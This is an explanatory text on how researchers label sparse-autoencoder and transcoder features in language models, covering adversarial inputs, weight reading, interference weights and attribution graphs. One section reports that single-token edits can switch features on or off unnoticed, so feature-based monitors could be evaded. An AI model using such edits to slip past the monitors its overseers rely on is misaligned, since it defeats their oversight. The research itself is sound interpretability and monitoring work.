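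Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing a function's highest and lowest points guarantees almost nothing about its other values, unless a lot is already known about the function. The proof only concerns guarantees, and real units may be more predictable, since people do learn something from synthesized visualizations. People can also deliberately make these visualizations misrepresent a unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion. For labelling, that means using them as a source of hypotheses.

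### Small changes that move a feature

An adversarial input is altered slightly to change what happens inside a network, while looking or reading much the same to a person. Pixels can change by tiny amounts but text can't, so a search over text has to try different tokens and keep those that change the feature's activation most.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily such changes move sparse-autoencoder features in two language models. They paired sentences about art with unrelated sentences about science, then tried to switch individual features on or off in the art sentence. This table shows how often replacing a single token was enough:

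| Goal | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a feature that is active only on the science sentence | 59% | 61% |
| Switch off a feature that is active only on the art sentence | 86% | 85% |
| Switch off one of the art sentence's ten strongest features | 34% | 33% |
| Switch on one of its ten least active features | 0% | 0% |

The zeros probably come from dead features, which never fire on anything. Li and colleagues prompted each model for the sentence's topic before and after the change. In 93–100% of the successful attacks they sampled, including some that added as many as three tokens, a language model judge found no notable difference between the answers.

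Some of these features may have responded correctly, so their labels aren't necessarily wrong. In one example, the search added the words "UAV AMC algorithms" to a sentence about Islamic architecture to make it resemble one about self-driving vehicles. A UAV is a drone, so a feature for autonomous vehicles arguably should fire on the new text, even though a summary of the sentence may stay the same.

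In other cases, the label may be wrong, or the feature may be fragile even though the label is right about ordinary text. Success rates alone don't distinguish these explanations, but trying the successful changes in other sentences can help. If the same tokens raise the activation almost everywhere, they are part of what the feature responds to, and the label should include them. Many of the supposed reasoning features described earlier behaved like this. If each change works only in the sentence for which the search found it, and the changes have nothing in common, fragility is the better explanation.

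A monitor that relies on a mislabeled feature makes errors in everyday use, which a better label may fix. Relabeling won't help if the feature is fragile, and the monitor may work well until someone tries to evade it. Li and colleagues conclude that these features may be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight, which is reasonable if the person writing the input has a motive to hide something.

### Inputs that separate rival labels

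The most informative inputs are those on which two plausible labels make different predictions. Take the invented feature from the first section, for which "harm" and "second-person fiction" are rival labels:

| Input | Prediction from "harm" | Prediction from "second-person fiction" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent text adventure | Fires | Fires | 0.7 |
| Weather report | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | 0 |
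| Peaceful text adventure | Doesn't fire | Fires | 0.5 |
| News report of an assault | Fires | Doesn't fire | 0 |

Suppose that one of the two labels is correct, that its predictions of firing are right 90% of the time, and that both labels seem equally likely at first. Both make the same prediction for a violent text adventure, so testing any number of these would leave the odds even. On a peaceful text adventure, the feature is nine times as likely to fire if "second-person fiction" is correct (0.9 / 0.1). If it fires, the probability of that label rises from 50% to 90%. The news report, if its result is independent, raises it to about 99%.

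Walker and colleagues' experiment used images on which two accounts of V1 disagreed. The standard models predicted that no image would evoke a stronger response than the best Gabor of the same contrast, but the researchers' network predicted that the synthesized images would. Photographs consistent with both accounts could not have distinguished them as clearly.

It's best to use several ordinary inputs of each kind, because one strange input might change a fragile feature's activation whichever label is correct. The design tests only the labels that someone has thought of. In the table, the label "the word 'you'" would make the same predictions as "second-person fiction", as long as the weather and news reports don't address the reader. A recipe containing the word "you" would distinguish the two labels. The invented feature wouldn't fire on it, which would rule out "the word 'you'".

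## Reading a feature from the weights that feed it

Researchers can read the weights that lead into a feature without running text through the model, and these weights can suggest labels nobody has thought to test. In principle, the weights also cover inputs nobody has collected yet.

### What stays the same on every input

As explained earlier, a transcoder feature contributes its activation times a fixed virtual weight to the total of a later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues derive this by replacing the earlier MLP's output with the transcoder's approximation of it. The approximation is a sum of decoder vectors (*d*₁, *d*₂ and so on), each multiplied by its feature's activation (*a*₁, *a*₂ and so on). For a later feature with encoder vector *e*, leaving out a constant:

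*e* · (MLP output) ≈ *a*₁(*d*₁ · *e*) + *a*₂(*d*₂ · *e*) + …

Each dot product is a virtual weight. If *d* is (2, 0, 1) and *e* is (0.5, 3, −0.4), the virtual weight is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the earlier feature has an activation of 5, it adds 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the later feature's total.

Sparse-autoencoder features on either side of an MLP have no fixed weight between them. A researcher could average the strength of their connection over many inputs, but the average might not match the strength on any single input.

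The formula for transcoders relies on some simplifications. It describes the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP, and it treats the rescaling between layers as multiplication by a constant. It also covers only the direct path, although an earlier feature can also act through features in between or through attention heads. For a head that carries information from an earlier token, the contribution is:

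contribution = attention score × (*p* · state at the earlier token)

The vector *p* is the later feature's encoder vector multiplied by the head's fixed weights. A researcher can use *p* like any other encoder vector to find what the feature would pick up through that head. But *p* doesn't show whether the head will attend to a given token, because the attention score depends on the input.

Some virtual weights may approximate connections in the model itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that most of the transcoders it examined contain a distinct cluster of features that each resemble a single MLP neuron. In this cluster, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors have cosine similarities above 0.6 with the input and output weights, respectively, of the same neuron. The other features have no such counterpart, so a virtual weight between two of them describes the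 transcoder and may not match how the model computes.

### De-embeddings

The state begins with the embedding, the vector for the token. Its dot product with a feature's encoder vector measures how strongly the token directly drives the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate this score for every token in the vocabulary and call the list a de-embedding.

For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. The label should probably be broader, since "chenko" is a typical Ukrainian ending and "oglu" a Turkish one. A de-embedding covers the whole vocabulary, so it can't miss a token the way a text corpus can. But someone still has to decide what the top-ranked tokens have in common, just as with top-activating inputs.

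De-embeddings can also work through an attention head. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and a head in layer 9 is known to carry the starting year to the end of the sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues looked for the first-layer features with the strongest fixed connections through this head to features in layer 10 that matter for the task. The top tokens of those first-layer features included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so chance is unlikely to explain this, although the researchers already knew what the head did.

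### The blind case studies

A researcher who has read a feature's top-activating passages may notice only the weights that fit them. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues studied randomly chosen features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small without reading any passages until they had settled on a hypothesis about the feature. Until then, they knew each passage only by its number in the dataset and each token only by its position. They could still measure activations and trace contributions on these passages, and use anything that depended on the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

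They describe one study in detail. The feature's activation exceeded 11 on 11 of 12,800 passages, and they picked one on which it reached 11.91 at position 37. They then traced what had contributed:

1. **Position 37.** Two first-layer features contributed strongly, and both had variants of the semicolon at the top of their de-embeddings. A feature in the seventh layer also contributed, and its strongest fixed connections from the first layer came from the same two features. The token was therefore probably a semicolon.
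2. **Position 36.** The top tokens for a contributing feature were years, such as 1973, 1971 and 1967.
3. **Position 35.** A seventh-layer feature contributed. Its strongest connections came from a feature for Eastern European surname endings and a feature for English surnames, such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins".
4. **Position 31.** The top token for a contributing feature was an opening parenthesis.

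The pattern was a parenthesis, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second passage gave a similar pattern, along with a feature for tokens such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. The top-activating passages were consistent with this guess, and the one they had traced contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

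They were slightly wrong to take position 35 as part of a surname. It must have been the comma after "Poeck", counting back from the semicolon. The surname feature was active just after the name, which is possible because attention had already moved information between tokens. The comma itself hardly affected the activation, which was 12.5 for "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 without the comma.

The paper's main text mentions both eight and nine studies, but the appendix lists nine:

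| Hypothesis | What the passages showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
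| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | Something that depends on the local context | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

That makes five successes, two partial successes and two failures. This is a good result for people who hadn't read the text, but nine features is a small sample, the researchers judged their own guesses, and one success was a correct prediction that a feature would make little sense. In seven of the studies, including four of the successes, the researchers also couldn't use information about which first-layer features were active on a passage, because those features often reveal the tokens almost directly.

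The failed guess "with a total estimated" fitted many of the strongest activations but few of the weaker ones. Dunefsky and colleagues had traced only passages on which the feature's activation exceeded 10, and this choice of passages determined which weights they looked at. Their reading of the circuit therefore had the same bias as a list of top-activating inputs, even though the weights were the same for every input.

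A different problem with the "caught" feature was that the transcoders had lost much of a distinction the original model makes. In the original model, the feature's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. The distinction could therefore be only faintly visible in the transcoders' weights, though the trace did show a small contribution from "was".

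### Automating the method with WeightLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated this kind of reading in a method called WeightLens, which needs neither a text corpus nor a language model to write the labels. It starts with the first layer and works its way up:

1. Calculate the feature's de-embedding and keep the tokens whose scores stand out. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. If the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a token in Gemma needs a score of at least 0.9.
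2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers and keep those that stand out by 3 standard deviations. Add the tokens in those features' labels to the list of candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model on its own, and keep it only if the feature fires.
4. Merge different forms of a word, such as "prepare" and "preparing".

A feature in layer 20 of Gemma that fires on "all" shows why WeightLens needs the second step. The top tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. But it has a very strong virtual weight from a feature in layer 18 whose de-embedding begins with variants of "all", so it can get the right word from that earlier feature.

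The third step removes irrelevant connections. For example, a feature in layer 21 fires mainly on insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest virtual weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Without this step, words from the FAQ feature would end up in the insect feature's label.

WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, coverage was lowest in the middle layers, where many features fire only in specific contexts. WeightLens checks each token by running it through the model alone, so a token that activates a feature only alongside certain other tokens fails the check.

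Golimblevskaia and colleagues used FADE to compare WeightLens labels for Gemma with two kinds of label based on activating passages. These are the averages over the ten layers they tested:

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 15 passages sampled from the top 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

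WeightLens has an advantage in clarity partly because clarity tests whether new text written to fit the label activates the feature, and WeightLens keeps only words that have already activated the feature on their own. The comparison is also limited to features for which WeightLens found a label. The other features tend to be difficult for every method, since Neuronpedia's labels for them are also worse.

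WeightLens labels have lower purity because they can be correct but incomplete. For example, one feature in layer 3 fires on both the token "receptor" and Python code that draws plots, but WeightLens finds only "receptor". The feature has a strong virtual weight from another feature for "plots" and "plotted", but WeightLens discards these words because neither activates the feature without the surrounding code. Neuronpedia's label mentions the plotting code but not "receptor".

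### Labels that depend on other labels

A virtual weight shows that one feature drives another, but not what the first feature means. In the invented example, the largest effective contribution came from feature B, labeled "second-person fiction". Suppose that label came from B's top-activating inputs, but B actually fired on any text that addresses the reader. Even a researcher who read every weight correctly would then mislabel the later feature, which could also fire on a recipe. Labeling B by what drives it would raise the same problem one layer earlier.

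Errors can also compound. If each label in a chain is right 90% of the time, given that the one before it was right, a label five steps along is right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that without their check, noise from the middle layers would quickly spoil the labels of later ones.

The chain can end at the tokens, because nobody has to interpret a token to know what it is. The blind case studies and WeightLens both end there. But a list of tokens describes second-person fiction poorly, because second-person fiction has no vocabulary of its own. The low coverage in Gemma and Llama suggests that the same is true of most of their features. To label those features from the weights, researchers have to rely on labels for the features in between or trace how the context was involved.

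### Interference weights

Some weights would not be meaningful even if every upstream feature were labeled perfectly. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that when features share limited space, the connections between them have to share it too, which creates connections that serve no purpose in the network.

For example, five features could share a two-dimensional space, with unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The network only has to pass each feature on to its own copy in the next layer. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other four. But five vectors can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so each feature also has a weight of 0.31 to the copies of its two neighbors and −0.81 to the other two.

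A bias can make the 0.31 harmless. If the bias is −0.35 and one feature is on, its neighbor's copy gets 0.31 − 0.35 = −0.04 and stays off. An error occurs only if a feature is off while both its neighbors are on, because its copy then gets 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27. When features are rarely on together, this error adds little to the network's loss, but anyone who reads the weights will still find connections between unrelated features.

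In this example, the useful weights are also the largest. Olah and colleagues built a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff can separate them.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in an 18-layer language model. They listed the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of them came from features with no clear connection to games.

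Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the harm from interference in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder to its MLP, and wrote out every fixed weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. The direct paths from tokens and positions to output tokens account for 21 million of these, but the token embeddings and output weights behind them contain only about 2.1 million learned numbers, so training cannot adjust all 21 million separately.

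For example, when the model has read "ACETYLCHOLINE" as far as "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. This example doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

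Turner and colleagues use two measures to find interference weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's loss. If a weight's helpfulness is negative, the model predicts better without it.

For a weight *w* that leads directly to an output token, effectiveness is:

effectiveness = ½*w*² × average of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*)

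Here *s* is the activation of the source (1 if it is a token that is present) and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the output token. A large weight has little effect if other paths keep *p* close to zero. This table uses invented numbers and averages only over places where "IN" has just occurred:

| | "IN" → "utions" | "IN" → "E" |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of the output token | 0.000001 | 0.2 |
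| How often it really comes next | Never | 20% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.0000045 | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness | −0.00000095 | +0.065 |

Ranking these connections by weight puts "utions" first, but in the real model that weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

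Raw weights are misleading for some features but not for others. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, but for one that fires on word endings in French and similar languages, they pointed to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, though some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. A researcher who sees only the raw weights can't easily tell which kind of feature they have.

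#### A newline feature

The same problem affects the weights that lead into a feature as well as those that lead out. One transcoder feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in repetitive blocks of code. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, so a reader might conclude that it fires at certain distances from the start. The weight from the newline token is positive but small enough to overlook easily.

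The position weights have almost no net effect, because position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Attention to earlier code, such as "public" and ");", drives the feature. This input is about as strong on spaces and other whitespace as on newlines, but the tokens other than newlines have strong negative weights that keep the feature off.

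Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention to code adds 5, the threshold is 4, the newline's weight is 0.2 and a space's weight is −3. The total is 5.2 on a newline, so the feature fires, but 2 on a space, so it doesn't. The feature distinguishes newlines mainly because their weight doesn't suppress it, as the space's weight does. WeightLens would probably find no label for this feature, since the newline's weight doesn't stand out and there is no code to attend to when a newline appears on its own.

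Ranking by effectiveness put the newline and the other whitespace tokens near the top. This ranking described the direct weights much better, but explaining when the feature fires still required examining the attention input on particular texts.

#### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, and random guessing would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first, rather than the least effective, raised the loss far more.

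The remaining 30% still leaves about 100 million weights to read, more than thirty times the original model's parameter count. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though many of these were too weak to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking would help much, and suggest looking for different units with sparser connections.

The outlook for labelling is somewhat better, because a label doesn't need to account for every small influence. About 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample. But finding those weights requires calculating helpfulness, and doing that for every weight would have taken too much computation even in this tiny model.

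### How the data comes back in

Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper correction that depends on which features are active together. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = virtual weight × (average of both activations multiplied together / average activation of the later feature)

For the game-name feature, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one from a feature for ultimate frisbee.

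The invented feature from the first section shows what the correction does. On the four inputs in the original table, its activations were 0.7, 0.5, 0 and 0. B was on for the first two inputs, so the average product is (0.7 + 0.5)/4 = 0.3. The average activation is also 0.3, which gives B a TWERA of 1.0 × 0.3/0.3 = 1.0. The last column adds a new kind of input that contains C without D, on which the feature's activation is 1.0:

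| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | TWERA on the four inputs | TWERA with the fifth input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| B (second-person fiction) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| D | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original inputs, TWERA corrects the mistake of naming the feature after C. But when a single new input is added, C ranks first. The virtual weights haven't changed, and C had the largest positive one from the start. TWERA had discarded C because the original data contained no case in which C mattered.

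TWERA also gives D a zero because it only counts inputs on which the later feature is active, so it misses that D keeps this feature off when C is on. Effectiveness captures this effect better because it recalculates the activation without D's weight. On text with both C and D, removing that weight raises the activation from 0 to 1.0.

Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness was otherwise similar to these earlier measures. Like them, it depends on data, and the team averaged it over about 537 million tokens of training text. Helpfulness can require even more data, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. A connection that matters only in rare situations will score low on all these measures, whether it is interference or a useful part of the network.

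The main attraction of reading raw virtual weights is that they don't depend on a dataset, but they mix useful connections with interference. Filtering out the interference requires a dataset, which weakens this advantage because the filtered weights describe what drives the feature on that kind of text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA relies heavily on the data, since some connections with tiny virtual weights get high scores because the two features are often active together.

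Filtered weights are still better evidence than a list of top-activating inputs, because they exclude a feature that merely tends to accompany the real cause if its virtual weight is zero. The unfiltered list is also worth keeping, because a large weight with no effect on ordinary text, like the one from C, may point to an input worth constructing and testing.

The unfiltered weights may also matter for safety. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one reason adversarial inputs work. They think it's quite likely that researchers can ignore these weights when studying a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced and say the assumption needs serious scrutiny.

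Restricting the domain can avoid much of the interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave models all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for a single number fed features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, which in turn fed features for the sum. A complete set of inputs also solves the problem of upstream labels within that domain, because researchers can see which additions activate each feature. However, the same features might do something else in ordinary text, and nobody can list every possible input for a feature such as "harm".

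Another approach is to train models with fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero. On a set of simple tasks, the parts of the network needed for each task, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. However, making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which the small circuits could misrepresent what the model computed.

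## Tracing what drove a feature on a particular input

A feature's incoming weights cover everything that could drive it, but on any one input most earlier features are off and contribute nothing. Researchers can therefore run the input, record which parts were active and calculate how much each contributed. For the invented feature from the first section, a trace of a violent text adventure splits the total of 0.7 into 0.2 from harm, 1.0 from second-person fiction and −0.5 from the bias. Tracing this one top-activating input is enough to show that harm isn't the main cause.

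### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of such a trace. Its nodes are tokens, features and possible next tokens, and each connection has a number for how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in six steps:

1. Train transcoders to stand in for the model's MLPs. In their version, each feature can write to the output of every later MLP, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers.
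2. Run the prompt through the original model. Record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the transcoders' error at each layer and token.
3. Hold all of these fixed. With the errors added back in, the replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on this prompt.
4. Split each active feature's total into contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
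6. Change some of the remaining features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The fourth step uses this formula:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection on this prompt

The connection strength sums the contributions of every route from the earlier feature to the later one through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The direct route contributes a fixed virtual weight, but the contributions through attention depend on the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the replacement model matches the original only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input.

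Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each contribution, scale the contributions entering each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply the results along each path. If "Dallas" provides 0.5 of a Texas feature's input and that feature provides 0.4 of the input to "Austin", the path counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20%.

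Most graphs trace back from an output token, but a researcher who wants to label a feature can trace back from the feature instead. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for an image-generation model. Each of its graphs covers one feature at one position and one generation step.

### From Dallas to Austin

A common example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. If the model computes the state first, the graph should contain a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that passes through something that represents Texas.

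This table uses invented numbers to show how a trace might split up the total of a Texas feature:

| Source | Activation | Connection on this prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| "State" feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Houston" feature | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Transcoder error | | | 0.5 |
| Bias | | | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **3.7** |

Dallas is clearly the main cause on this input. But someone who saw only this trace might label the feature "Dallas" and miss its equally strong connection from the Houston feature, which contributes nothing here because that feature is off.

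Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. They found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked 23 of them with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those Anthropic researchers had found in a different model.

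Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons carry the intermediate step. This is good evidence that the model works out the state, but not much evidence about the other 234 neurons.

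### Where the names come from

A graph shows that one node drove another, but researchers still have to name the nodes, and they mostly do this from top-activating inputs. Ameisen and colleagues look at the passages that activate a feature most, some that activate it less, and the tokens the feature promotes. For abstract features, they may also look at the connections in the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

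A name can fit a node's role on one prompt without describing the node in general. In the Llama example, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". Both neurons may well help the model answer this question, but the group names would be poor labels for them on other text.

Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against the complete set of additions described earlier, which is rarely possible. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from dataset examples. For example, they had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, based on the text that followed its activations. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so it need not fire on 7 + 8, even though that sum also ends in 5. The researchers expect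 the problem to be much worse for features that represent subtly different kinds of refusal.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces the top-activating passages with prompts written for the purpose. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Fixed rules then name each feature from its responses. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B peaks on "is" in the original Dallas prompt, so it might look like a feature for that word. On the new prompts it also fires on "as" and "the", and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital city", so the rules name it "say capital".

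To test whether the features' names were accurate, Birardi and Paulo turned down the features named after another state's city, state and capital, and turned up those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. They also tried using only some of these groups, and searched for a strength that would change the model's answer to Austin. This succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states. Random features, matched for number and layer, never changed the answer to Austin. Features chosen by influence rather than by name did so for at most 6 states.

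Human-made groups worked for 38 states, but only the Texas side of each swap had human labels, which limits the comparison with people. The method succeeded on 73% of swaps between all pairs of states, but on only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. A successful swap mainly shows that the features affect the answer as their names suggest, and is weaker evidence about what makes them fire.

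### CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens alongside WeightLens, for features that depend on context. It traces what made a feature fire and then gives a language model only the relevant parts of each passage:

1. Sample 100 passages per feature from 20 bands of activation strength, so that both weak and strong activations are represented.
2. Calculate how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head. Keep the tokens that stand out, along with the one on which the feature fired, and hide the rest.
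3. List the earlier features and attention heads that contributed on each passage, and group the passages with similar lists.
4. Have a language model label each group, then combine these labels into one description.

The similarity of two lists is the number of causes they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one passage has causes P, Q and R and another has Q, R and S, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Two passages about different subjects can therefore be in the same group if the network processed them in the same way.

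Feature L12F619 (number 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B) shows how hiding the other tokens can help. The words on which it fires have something in common within each group, but the general pattern is clear only from the tokens that contributed through attention. Each word the feature fires on refers to something that the text has mentioned explicitly or marks with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

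The average number of groups per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These numbers depend on how similar two lists must be to be grouped together, so they aren't counts of separate meanings. With the usual setting, a feature for colors had one group for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, while a white flower and a grey mouse fit in neither. A looser setting put all of these passages in one group, which gave a clearer label.

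Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the labels with ones that a language model had written from ordinary activating passages. These are the average FADE scores over ten layers, with CircuitLens using only information about inputs:

| Method | Text searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, all activation levels | 24 million tokens | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
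| CircuitLens, top activations | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary passages, top activations | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The labels from the smaller dataset do much worse on responsiveness and purity, so the paper's description of them as competitive is fair only for clarity. Adding tokens from WeightLens and information about the feature's outputs raised the three scores to 0.51, 0.58 and 0.49, but a large gap remains on responsiveness and purity.

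The last two rows are the better test of tracing, because both methods used the same large dataset and sampled from the top. Tracing improved clarity considerably, responsiveness somewhat and purity hardly at all. Tracing also takes more compute. Analyzing the inputs of 1,000 features takes about eight hours on one high-end GPU, so a million features would take about 8,000 hours at the same rate.

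### ADAG and locality bias

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole process of tracing a circuit, grouping its neurons and describing the groups. They calculate two things for each neuron on each prompt:

input attribution of token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ

output contribution to token *j* = *m* × ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activation, *x*ᵢ is the vector for input token *i*, and *y*ⱼ is the model's score for *j* as the next token. The derivatives measure how much one quantity would change if another changed slightly. If *m* is 2 and the score for "Austin" rises by 0.3 for each unit of *m*, the neuron contributes 0.6 to that score. The two lists of numbers make up the neuron's attribution profile.

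ADAG groups neurons whose input and output profiles are both similar, which puts neurons with opposite effects in separate groups. One language model describes which input tokens drive a group, and another describes which output tokens the group promotes or suppresses.

The argument for using these profiles is that the usual evidence has a "locality bias". Highlighted activations and lists of promoted tokens both describe a neuron at the place where it fires, so they leave out the influence of distant earlier tokens and any effect on later text. The criticism applies less to top-activating passages that include plenty of surrounding text, because a reader can look for the cause there, although the highlighting doesn't show where in that text to look.

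Arora and colleagues tested how much neurons depend on nearby tokens, using 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, they found the 20 strongest activations among the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents, then traced what contributed to them. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the neuron's activation only in the first three layers, and accounted for less and less in later layers. In those later layers, most of the attribution goes to a special start-of-text token. Arora and colleagues exclude this token, so their result describes only how the remaining attribution is distributed.

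They then compared descriptions by a language model with those by a human expert for eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit. The scores come from simulation, applied to attributions and contributions instead of activations:

| | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution, average | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output contribution, average | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| Input attribution, "Dallas" group | 0.784 | 0.941 |
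| Input attribution, "say Austin" group | 0.665 | 0.437 |

The language model did about as well as the expert on inputs and better on outputs. But the comparison favors the model, because its score comes from the best of 20 descriptions, selected with the same test. The test also used the prompts the descriptions were written from, so a high score doesn't show that a description will work on new text.

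When ADAG analyzed all the questions about state capitals without human help, it produced a group of neurons that it labeled "Dallas Texas". Setting these neurons to zero on the Dallas question reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a different group, labeled "capital city first token", made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Both results fit the labels, though removing most other groups had little effect.

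The two groups did not generalize equally well. On a similar question about California, removing "capital city first token" made the model answer "California" with 87.1% probability. But removing "Los Angeles California" left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a little below the 93–94% after most other removals. Someone who traced only the Dallas question might have expected the city's neurons to matter much more.

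### What attention and errors hide

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally that later says "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt".

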